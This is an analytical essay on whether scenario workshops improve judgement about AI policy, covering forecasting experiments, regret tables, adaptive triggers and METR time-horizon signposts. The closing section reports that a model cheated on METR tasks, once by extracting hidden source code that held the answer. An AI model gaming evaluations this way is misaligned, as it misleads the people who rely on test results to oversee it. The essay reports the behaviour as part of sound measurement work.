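Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They imagined ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities on the Canadian question added up to 158%. The experts had worked through increasingly specific stories, such as one in which Quebec secedes and Alberta is drawn towards the United States, and each seemed plausible while they were thinking about it.

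The effect was stronger for specialists than for educated people from other fields, and stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios where things stayed the same. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that more detail made the effect worse. An AI workshop usually meets all three conditions, since organisers invite specialists and give them detailed scenarios of dramatic change.

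Tetlock also compared "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, with "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes are normally the better forecasters, but the exercises misled them more. Hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories, and their accuracy stayed the same, as Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes. Foxes took the unlikely scenarios seriously and became less accurate. When Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes tended to keep the new proportions between the scenarios, like the official in the example who divides everything by 1.4.

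Probabilities that total 158% are wrong whether or not Canada breaks up, but the evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy is weaker. The experts lost accuracy because they raised the chances of events that did not happen, and since the exercise covered only two subjects, the result depends heavily on how those two turned out. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise would have improved their scores. A workshop that makes people expect more change will look harmful in quiet years and valuable in turbulent ones. AI has recently changed much faster than Canada's borders, so the loss of accuracy may not carry over to workshops on AI.

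### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

*Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments on the ranges people give for uncertain quantities. MBA students chose strategic issues they knew and estimated figures such as a company's profit margin or market share. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less confident. Schoemaker argues that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People find detailed stories too believable, so a story about an outcome outside their range persuades them to widen it.

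Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*. They had 186 psychology students read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then make forecasts for the next fifty years on topics including world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario increased confidence, and students who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

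The two studies measured slightly different things. Someone who widens a forecast of world population from 9–10 billion to 8–11 billion has become less certain about the number, but may feel surer that the forecast is sensible. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished between the two, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect participants' uncertainty about the quantity itself. Their study also had a control group. Schoemaker's did not, so his students might have widened their ranges simply because they had spent more time on the question.

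### Transport experts in three workshops

The research closest to a government workshop comes from American transport planning. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied three one-day workshops at which company executives, public planners and other specialists advised agencies on real investments for the next 30 years. The first two went as follows:

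1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how certain the expert was.
2. The researchers assigned the experts to scenarios at random, while keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. Everyone read about one scenario at home.
3. In the morning, groups of 10 to 15 discussed their scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. They then answered the original questions again.
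4. In the afternoon, all the groups met, watched videos about every scenario and explained their votes to one another. They answered the questions a final time.

At an ocean port, where experts assessed 15 investments, their average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it. At a state transport department, the spread of confidence did not change significantly either. But in 198 of 285 cases at the port, an expert changed their advice on an investment or their degree of certainty.

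The workshop had no control group because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. People often answer slightly differently when asked the same question a few days later, so the workshop probably caused fewer than 198 changes. Nobody can say yet whether 81% confidence was too high, because it will take decades to see whether the investments succeed.

The morning sessions had a clearer effect. Of the opinions that experts at the port changed, 47% became more favourable to the investment. The share was 63% for investments that the expert's group had voted useful in its scenario, and 31% for those it had voted wasteful. Experts who had been completely certain at the start changed about 36% of their answers, compared with about 71% for all experts at the port.

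The questionnaire asked what the agency should do, not what it should do if the scenario came true. Yet the experts' advice still depended on which future they had been randomly assigned to study. Some of this effect may have come from other people in the group, because a colleague's good argument for a railway could influence both the vote and the questionnaire answers. Either way, a group that has studied only one future is likely to recommend policies too closely suited to that future. The Ottawa workshop also gave each group one scenario before the plenary session. Its organisers could have checked for this effect by collecting individual recommendations before the workshop and again after the plenary.

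### One scenario or several

After using several scenarios, Schoemaker's students became less confident, Kuhn and Sniezek's became more confident, and the transport experts' confidence did not change on average. The experiments therefore do not show that a single scenario makes people overconfident and that using several corrects this.

Showing people a second scenario can make their judgement worse. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product sales and a stock market index, assuming that a best or worst case came true. Some saw only that scenario, and others also saw its opposite. Those who saw both made more extreme forecasts and felt more confident about them. The worst case looks worse beside the best case, although a forecast for one scenario should not depend on whether people have also read the other.

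The conflict between the studies probably comes more from differences in how they measured confidence, whether they used a control group and how much participants knew about the subject than from the number of scenarios. The number of scenarios matters more for which policies people recommend, since a single scenario can pull them towards the policies that suit it.

### Newer trials of accuracy

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, 2019) randomly divided 68 business students into three groups. All saw charts of 20 weeks of invented sales for six phones and tablets, and forecast the next week's sales. One group saw only the charts, another also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and the third also read a strongly worded pair. The sales varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was always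 the best forecast.

| Group | Average error (units) |
|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Charts and strong scenarios | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software, for comparison | 10.7 |

Scenarios increased the error by about 40% and did not reduce overconfidence. Of the 408 forecasts, 402 implied that sales varied less than they really did. Goodwin and colleagues think the students gave too much weight to the latest week. If sales had just risen, the optimistic scenario seemed to confirm the rise and the students discounted the pessimistic one. Similarly, participants in an AI workshop held just after the release of an impressive model might pay too little attention to a scenario in which progress slows.

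However, the test put scenarios at a disadvantage. The variation was random, so the scenarios contained no useful information and the students would have done best to ignore them. A scenario for officials, by contrast, may describe a real danger that they had missed.

*Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) reports a larger test, with owners of small American companies. The researchers paid the owners to forecast their sales for the next quarter and compared the forecasts with payment records. Over five years, only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of the true figure. In two of the ten survey rounds, with 2,480 responses between them, the researchers had a random selection of owners consider different scenarios before forecasting, an idea from research on successful forecasters. This had no measurable effect on the owners' bias, accuracy or excessive certainty.

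This study has the strongest design of these, because Bloom and colleagues registered the trial in advance, randomised it and could check the answers. But the owners considered scenarios during a 10- to 12-minute online survey, and the scenarios concerned businesses they knew well and looked only three months ahead. The trial is good evidence against adding a quick scenario exercise to a routine forecast, though a day of argument among officials from different ministries might work differently.

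### Framing, robust choices and flexibility

Defenders of scenarios can reply that they want better decisions, not better forecasts. A good decision should not depend on how the options are worded. A minister should respond the same way to a policy that keeps 90% of hospitals online during a cyberattack and one that lets 10% go offline. People whose choices change with the wording show framing bias. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced this bias. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students judged that quality themselves, as Phadnis and colleagues point out. People who have enjoyed a thorough discussion may well rate their decisions highly.

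*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) directly compares scenarios with forecasts in an experiment about a fishery. Participants had to recommend a strategy that served several goals despite great uncertainty, using a computer tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the available strategies in much the same way, so the experiment offers little support for the claim that scenarios widen the search. But the scenario group chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures significantly more often, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst cases. Lempert helped to develop robust decision making, a method that favours such strategies, so it would be useful for researchers with no stake in the method to repeat the experiment.

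Tetlock's results are a reason for caution about paying more attention to the worst case. Whether it helps depends on how much harm unnecessary preparation would do. Officials who overestimate the risk of a cyberattack and buy offline backups for hospitals waste some money at worst. But if they overestimate the risk that a rival will soon have a decisive AI system, they might start a race to build one.

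Scenarios may also make people prefer options they can change later. In the third transport workshop, 27 experts chose how a federal agency should invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure, from border crossings to ports. The options ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside for that type, the most flexible. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% after it, while support for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%. But the questionnaire identified which options were more flexible, which may have suggested the desired answer. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers from only 27 people as independent, so the result is less certain than it seems.

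A government that is unsure about AI may want an international commitment it can easily revise, but the other side will trust such a commitment less. If workshops lead every delegation to prefer more flexible options, they could improve each country's own planning but make a binding agreement harder to reach.

The organisers' reading material can influence all of these choices. Laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduate students tested the effect of first showing participants real but one-sided information about the business environment. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports that such information can dramatically change how participants view the future and which scenarios they develop. Even a workshop where participants write their own scenarios therefore needs a balanced background paper, and delegations from rival countries should be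 able to add to it.

### A survey at Harvard

A before-and-after survey on AI comes from a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

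*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matches the anonymous survey answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely without outside intervention. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Confidence in the estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident.

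Most people (54) kept their estimate in the same range, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised it and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This is the reverse of Tetlock's finding that specialists were the most easily swayed, though ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Participants also rated their prior knowledge only after the event, so some may have rated it lower because the talk had surprised them.

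There was no control group. Outside news is unlikely to have changed many minds within an hour, but the audience may have reconsidered because they answered the same question twice. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and note that people who choose to attend an event with such a title are not typical. The audience's average estimate was already far above the 16% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although that survey did not ask them to assume companies would be left alone.

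The event cannot stand in for a trial of scenario workshops, because the audience heard an argument for one conclusion, with objections, and nobody worked through several futures or chose a policy for each. Kestin and Soares measured whether people found the danger more probable. That is the aim of a persuasive talk, but in a workshop it might be a side effect or even a fault. Workshop organisers would need to know whether officials made more consistent estimates and better decisions, and the Harvard survey did not measure either. It does suggest that an hour of discussion can both change newcomers' estimates of AI risk and make them more confident. If workshops have a similar effect, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who grew more worried about war as they ran dozens of games, may have experienced it themselves.

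### Adding forecasting questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose a way to use imaginative scenarios while limiting their influence on people's estimates. For each long-term scenario, analysts would write a cluster of short-term questions whose answers indicate whether the world is moving towards it. Skilled forecasters would then give probabilities for these questions and update them as news arrived. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, the questions include whether Chinese growth would exceed 10% in 2023 and whether China would control a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020.

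Every question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which requires that somebody who could see the future be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will METR report before 2028 that a model can complete 1,000-hour software tasks half of the time?" passes this test, while "Will AI become dangerous?" does not. Precise questions make people less likely to see confirmation of a favourite scenario everywhere. A varied cluster of questions also reduces the risk that people will base their judgement on one misleading sign.

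Forecasters have a record of success with such questions. In a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to secret information. But Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best do little better than guessing when events are three to five years away. CSET's *Future Indices* describes Foretell, a project that used crowds of forecasters to make broad scenarios about technology and security more measurable. It quotes the same researchers' warning that requiring questions precise enough to score excludes "big" ones. For example, a government that wants to know whether AI will threaten its security cannot learn that from any single test result.

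Some long-term forecasts may be possible when the subject changes slowly. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. AI capabilities do not change slowly, though the number of countries able to make advanced chips might.

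Many scenario planners object to using probabilities at all. They argue that the future has too many possibilities to calculate the odds, and that people should judge scenarios only by whether they are plausible. Probabilities could also reopen the dispute that scenarios let governments set aside. If somebody gives a scenario a 5% chance, one delegation may refuse to discuss it, and another may suspect that the estimate is politically motivated.

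This objection is stronger against probabilities for whole scenarios than against those for short-term questions. Suppose two governments agree that the answer to the METR question has a 60% chance of being "yes" if the world is heading for very rapid progress, and a 20% chance otherwise. A "yes" then triples the odds of rapid progress, whatever each government believed before. A government that started at 5% should move to about 14%, and one that started at 40% to about 67%. They still disagree, but they agreed in advance on what the evidence would mean, and neither had to reveal its starting estimate.

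They would still have to agree on the 60% and the 20%, which may be difficult when a higher number strengthens the case for a policy one side dislikes. The organisers could introduce the questions only at the end of the day, after participants have explored every scenario, so that nobody has an early figure to use as an excuse for ignoring one.

### A controlled trial with officials

A convincing trial would separate the effect of scenarios from the effect of spending a day thinking about AI. Organisers could randomly assign officials to three versions of the same workshop, with equal time, similar facilitators and the same factual background paper:

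| Version | What the officials do |
|---|---|
| Briefing | Discuss the facts and possible policies, without scenarios |
| One scenario | Work through one scenario, chosen at random from four |
| Four scenarios | Work through all four |

Comparing the first and third versions would show whether scenarios add anything. The second would show how far a single future steers people towards the policies that suit it. Governments that want all their officials to benefit could invite the briefing group to a full workshop after the trial, which would avoid the difficulty Phadnis and colleagues faced.

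Officials would answer questions alone before the workshop, at the end of it and three months later. They would give probabilities for a set of outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, so that researchers could check whether the total rose above 100%. They would also forecast about 30 events due within a year. Researchers would score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so lower scores are better. An official who gave 70% to an event would score 0.09 if it happened and 0.49 if it didn't.

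To measure the quality of decisions, the researchers would ask the officials to recommend a response to a crisis that none of the scenarios had covered. To test for framing bias, half the officials would read a version that described the options as gains, and half would read one that described them as losses. Experts who did not know which workshop an official had attended would rate the recommendations. The researchers would publish their hypotheses and scoring rules beforehand.

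The trial would have to be much larger than the Ottawa workshop. If officials were assigned individually and had no discussion, about 63 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. But officials in the same discussion influence one another, so ten people in one group provide less evidence than ten people working separately. If the correlation between answers within a group were 0.1, using groups of ten would multiply the number needed by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each version would then need about 120 officials in 12 groups, or 360 people in all.

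No single government is likely to spare that many senior officials for an experiment, but several could run it together. RAND's ten exercises on an AI-generated virus had 119 participants in total, almost enough for one of the three versions. Each country would need to run all three versions in its own language, because otherwise differences between countries could be mistaken for effects of the workshop format.

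## Testing policies and setting triggers

Once a workshop has several scenarios and a list of possible policies, participants can run a stress test, which checks how a policy would perform in each scenario. The Government Office for Science encourages British officials to do this with its 2026 scenarios. Because those scenarios are meant for every department, the office advises each team to make them more specific by asking what each one would mean for its own field. The team can then see how it would have to adapt a policy in each scenario, or whether a plan would still work after a sudden shock.

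### Two countries and three policies

Suppose two governments want similar rules for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and they are comparing three policies. Under licensing, a company needs permission before it trains a very large model. Under transparency only, it has to publish its safety tests and report accidents, but needs no permission. The third policy begins with transparency only, and licensing starts at a test result the governments agree on in advance.

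The scenarios follow the three paths in the British set, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030. Each government scores every policy from 0 to 10. The scores below are invented. Country 1 has a large AI industry, so unnecessary licences would cost it a lot. Country 2 imports most of its AI and worries more about accidents.

The numbers in brackets show regret, which is the difference between what a policy achieves in a scenario and what the best available policy would have achieved there:

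regret = best score in the scenario − score of this policy in the scenario

| Country 1 | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 4 (5) | 6 (1) | 8 (0) | 5 |
| Transparency only | 9 (0) | 5 (2) | 1 (7) | 7 |
| Transparency with a licensing trigger | 7 (2) | 7 (0) | 6 (2) | 2 |

| Country 2 | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
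|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 7 (0) | 7 (1) | 8 (0) | 1 |
| Transparency only | 6 (1) | 4 (4) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Transparency with a licensing trigger | 6 (1) | 8 (0) | 7 (1) | 1 |

If progress slows, the best policy for Country 1 is transparency only, which scores 9. Licensing scores 4, so its regret is 9 − 4 = 5. A cautious government can choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret. Under this rule, Country 1 would choose the trigger, while in Country 2 the trigger ties with licensing. The trigger is therefore the policy both can accept, although it is the best policy only if progress continues at its present pace.

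The governments can reach this result without agreeing on how likely a take-off is. They don't need to share the same values either, because each scores the policies by its own standards. A 7 from one country may therefore mean something quite different from a 7 from the other, so nobody should add their scores together.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which is also its main weakness. Suppose Country 1 believes that progress has an 80% chance of slowing, a 15% chance of continuing and a 5% chance of taking off. The transparency-only policy has an expected score of 0.8 × 9 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.0 for Country 1, compared with 6.95 for the trigger. A minister who trusts those probabilities has a good reason to reject the compromise.

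The ranking can also change when somebody adds a policy to the list. Suppose a delegation proposes a pause in training large models, which scores 1, 3 and 10 in Country 2. The best score for a take-off rises from 8 to 10. Licensing then has a largest regret of 2 and the trigger has 3, so licensing ranks first. If the delegation instead proposed subsidies for safer AI, with scores of 3, 10 and 2, licensing would have a largest regret of 3 and the trigger would rank first with 2. Country 2 would choose neither the pause nor the subsidies, since each has a largest regret of 6. But a delegation that understood the arithmetic could add one of them to help the policy it preferred.

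To prevent this, the governments could fix the list of policies before anyone gives a score. They could also set a minimum score that a policy has to reach in every scenario. If the minimum is 6, only the trigger passes in Country 1, while licensing and the trigger both pass in Country 2. With a set minimum, adding a policy cannot change whether the others pass. However, the result then depends heavily on the minimum chosen, because at 7 no policy would pass in Country 1.

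The most fragile number in the example is Country 1's score of 6 for the trigger in a take-off, which holds only if licensing starts in time. If the trigger comes too late, the country effectively has transparency only, so the score falls to 1 and the largest regret rises from 2 to 7.

### Robust decision making

Participants can score three scenarios by hand. Robust decision making, the computer-based method of Lempert and colleagues, tests policies against thousands of futures. It works as follows:

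1. The parties list the possible policies, the outcomes they care about and the uncertain factors. Analysts build one or more computer models that connect them.
2. The computer runs each policy thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time.
3. The parties decide what counts as failure, such as a regret above a certain level, and the analysts mark every run in which a policy fails.
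4. An algorithm searches for a few simple conditions that most of the failures have in common. This step is called scenario discovery.
5. The parties change the policy to deal with those conditions and repeat the runs.

Participants in this kind of workshop start with a policy, and the scenarios are the conditions that make it fail, whereas in an ordinary workshop they start with scenarios and then ask how a policy would do in them. Starting with the policy lets them leave probability until the end, when they only have to ask whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about.

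For example, imagine 10,000 runs of the trigger policy, of which 1,200 fail. The algorithm finds 1,000 runs in which AI capabilities double in less than four months and governments need more than a year to start licensing, and the policy fails in 900 of them. The density is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, so the policy nearly always fails under these conditions. The coverage is 900 out of 1,200, or 75%, so a quarter of the failures happen under other conditions. Narrower conditions would usually raise the density but lower the coverage. Instead of reading 10,000 results, an official can use the summary that the policy usually fails if AI improves quickly and the law changes slowly.

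Analysts have used robust decision making for water supply, where engineers can check models of rivers and reservoirs against decades of measurements. AI policy has no tested model that can predict how much licensing would reduce the chance of a serious accident, how many developers would move abroad, or how a rival government would respond. Governments also have no agreed way to weigh an accident against lost economic growth, so they could not easily define failure.

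The method allows for disagreement about the model, since analysts can run several. But results based on guesses are still guesses, and testing 10,000 combinations may give officials too much confidence in them. For now, the method is more promising for narrow questions, such as how far a cyberattack would spread through a country's hospitals or whether a trigger would leave enough time to act.

### Robust options for Europe

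People who test broader AI policies have to rely on expert judgement. CFG's *AI Preparedness* looks for measures that would help Europe in all five of the think tank's scenarios, from a plateau to a take-off. The team began with more than 40 measures, and evaluators rated each one for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each measure and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept 20 measures that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to the evaluators' confidence and favourites. It flagged a measure as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw a significant downside in a particular scenario.

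CFG considers six of the 20 recommendations very urgent. It wants Europe to unify its capital markets, hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and create zones where companies can quickly get permits for data centres. It also wants AI-powered cyber defences for critical infrastructure, research on making models harder to misuse, and more basic research on AI safety. The other 14 include a jointly governed AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and partnerships with the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India.

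The case for unified capital markets shows how a policy can be tested against different scenarios. If a few companies dominate AI or the US and China race each other, Europe would need large sums to build alternatives. In a take-off, it would have to raise money very quickly. If governments negotiate, its own technical capacity would give it more influence. In a plateau, the money would still help companies adopt AI, though CFG finds this less urgent. But CFG also rates the measure's political tractability as low and its difficulty as high, so it could fail because member states never agree to it, even though it would be useful in every scenario.

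The evaluators assessed the measures one at a time, but CFG warns governments against adopting only some of them, because they depend on one another. The joint laboratory, for instance, would need the computing power from the special zones. The ratings therefore don't show how half the package would perform, and European governments would probably adopt half at most.

A measure that is robust for Europe may also look threatening elsewhere. CFG wants to strengthen Europe's leverage over the semiconductor supply, which could protect it in an arms race but might also make other powers more suspicious. CFG itself notes that today's policies affect which futures become possible. For an international agreement, the other countries would also need to rate each measure. They might rate highly the proposal that Europe act as a broker between rivals by offering tools for verifying agreements, such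 as hardware tracking and tamper-evident records.

### "No regrets" and "necessary bets"

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the policies in the Ottawa report into "no regrets" measures, which would probably help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The "no regrets" measures include stronger cyber defences, support for displaced workers, monitoring of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The "necessary bets" for the scenario with a rogue superintelligence include emergency "kill switches", stockpiles and citizen defence brigades.

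"No regrets" has a looser meaning here than in the formula. A policy has zero regret in every scenario only if no other policy on the list does better in any of them, and none of the three policies in the example meets this standard. A measure can be useful in every scenario and still be a poor use of money. A measure on the "no regrets" list may even be harmful in one scenario. Wider access to computing power is on that list, for example, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota also describe open access to chips as a reason more developers would reach the frontier. That would make it harder to stop every developer from building an uncontrollable system.

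Governments would normally adopt the "no regrets" measures and only prepare the bets, introducing them if necessary. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may have to implement both as soon as possible, because AI capabilities could advance suddenly and the downsides of acting now are modest compared with the severity of the worst outcomes.

This argument is strongest for bets that do little harm if the scenario never happens. Let *p* be the probability of the scenario, *L* the loss that the measure would prevent there, *c* its cost, and *h* the harm it would do in all other scenarios. Acting now is better than never acting if:

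*p* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

In an invented case, the scenario has a 5% chance, and the measure costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 100. The expected benefit is 5, so the measure is worthwhile only if the harm it does in other scenarios is less than about 3.2. Isolated backup networks would probably pass, because they do almost no harm. The result is less clear for another of the bets, protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation" between AI powers. These might prevent a war between two countries that each have a superintelligence, but negotiating them could also create suspicion between countries that would otherwise have stayed on good terms.

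Some of the bets also conflict. For a world where AI stalls, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest removing regulations that slow its adoption. For a world where AI approaches human level, they suggest joint international limits on how much of society countries automate. A government can't fully implement both, but it could study which regulations to remove and negotiate how the limits would work.

Many measures should also be compared with waiting for a warning, rather than with never acting. If the warning comes early enough, a government that waits avoids the measure's cost and harm in every future where the measure isn't needed. The case for starting now is therefore good when a measure takes longer to complete than the warning would allow, as research on controlling AI or a treaty with inspections probably would, but weak when a minister can sign an order within a week.

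### Signposts and adaptive pathways

A signpost is an observable indicator that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. A trigger is a value of that indicator at which an agreed action begins. Both the Ottawa participants and the officials in the European crisis exercises asked for agreed thresholds of this kind.

Planners can link several policies with triggers to form an adaptive pathway. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) describe a method for this in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, using water management in the Dutch Rhine delta as their example. They first identify the conditions under which each policy would stop meeting its goals. They then work out which policies could replace it and draw the possible sequences like a metro map. Finally, they choose the first steps, keep later options open, and decide what to monitor.

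Suppose a dyke protects a town until the sea has risen by half a metre. One engineer expects this in 2050 and another in 2090. They can still agree that, in either scenario, the town will need a higher dyke once the sea has risen that far, and that construction must begin some years earlier.

Governments that disagree about the pace of AI could use the same approach. They might start with transparency, move to licensing when models reach one level of ability, and stop training more capable models at another. A government that expects progress to slow would sign because it thinks it will never need the later steps, while one that expects a take-off would sign because it thinks they will come soon. The British scenarios suit this approach because the Government Office for Science thinks the world could move from one scenario to another.

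AI is harder to manage this way than rising water. A town can raise its dyke later, but a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so some pathways close permanently. An industry that has grown under light rules will also have more money to oppose stricter ones. Gauges can measure sea level quite precisely, but researchers disagree about how to measure the abilities of AI.

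### How early to set a trigger

The best-known candidate for a signpost is METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It records how long skilled professionals take to do a set of mostly software tasks, though for some tasks it estimates the time instead. AI models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people.

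The Government Office for Science cites a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months.

A government needs time to act after it sees a signpost. It may have to pass a law, hire inspectors and negotiate with other countries. If a quantity doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) during a lead time of *L* months. To finish before AI reaches a dangerous level, the government has to start at:

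trigger = danger level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Take a danger level of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. This number is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that danger begins there. With a doubling time of three months, the triggers are:

| Time needed to act | Doublings in that time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 80 hours |
| 6 months | 2 | 40 hours |
| 1 year | 4 | 10 hours |
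| 2 years | 8 | 37.5 minutes |

A government that needed a year should have started when AI's time horizon was 10 hours, a level that AI had already passed in February 2026. One that needed two years should have started when the time horizon was under 40 minutes. METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about an hour, to its chart in April 2025. A parliament would hardly have begun licensing AI companies then because a model could do an hour of programming.

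Each time the danger level is halved, governments lose one doubling time, or three months, of warning. If the danger begins at 40 hours instead of 160, a government that needs a year to act should have started at 2.5 hours.

### What newer measurements change

A calculation from two points is fragile. An exponential curve will pass through any two rising points, so they can't show whether growth was exponential. METR compared several curves using models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential one fitted much better than a straight line. But the estimated doubling time depends on the period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In November 2026, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, gave about 3.6 months. With a danger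 level of 160 hours, these rates produce the following triggers:

| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Trigger with one year to act | Trigger with two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours | 12 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 23 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 9 hours | 33 minutes |
| Report of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |

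Faisal also reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (roughly 40 hours). This is above every trigger in the table except the 44 hours in the first row. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would go from 40 to 160 hours in about seven months. The main conclusion therefore still holds with the newer figures. A government that needs a year to act is probably already late for this danger level.

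The newer figures also show how far off a simple extrapolation can be. If the February 2026 level of 12 hours had doubled every three months, it would have reached 96 hours in November, more than twice the reported level. Progress may have been slower than the formula assumed, but METR also changed its tasks in between, so the February and November levels are not strictly comparable.

The trigger also depends on the starting figure. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made later progress look faster. If the true figure for March 2024 had been 8 minutes instead of 4, the doubling time would have been about 3.5 months. The trigger for a government that needs a year to act would have been about 15 hours, and the 12-hour figure for February 2026 would not have reached it.

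Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with the early part of the curve. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those that take people 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The British calculation starts at 4 minutes, so several of its 7.5 doublings were unusually easy. This is a reason to expect later doublings to take longer, unless the underlying progress speeds up.

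The time horizon itself is less certain than its rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the estimates of people's times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The February 2026 time horizon of 12 hours could then have been about 5 or 28 hours. If time horizons double every three months, an error of that size adds or removes about three and a half months of warning.

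METR also has few tasks long enough to test the best models. In May 2026 it added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The danger level in the example is ten times higher, so a trigger at 10 hours would have been near the upper end of what METR could measure, and a later one would have been beyond it. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and includes much longer tasks.

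### When a model cheats on the test

Even one model can fall on both sides of a threshold. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
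|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

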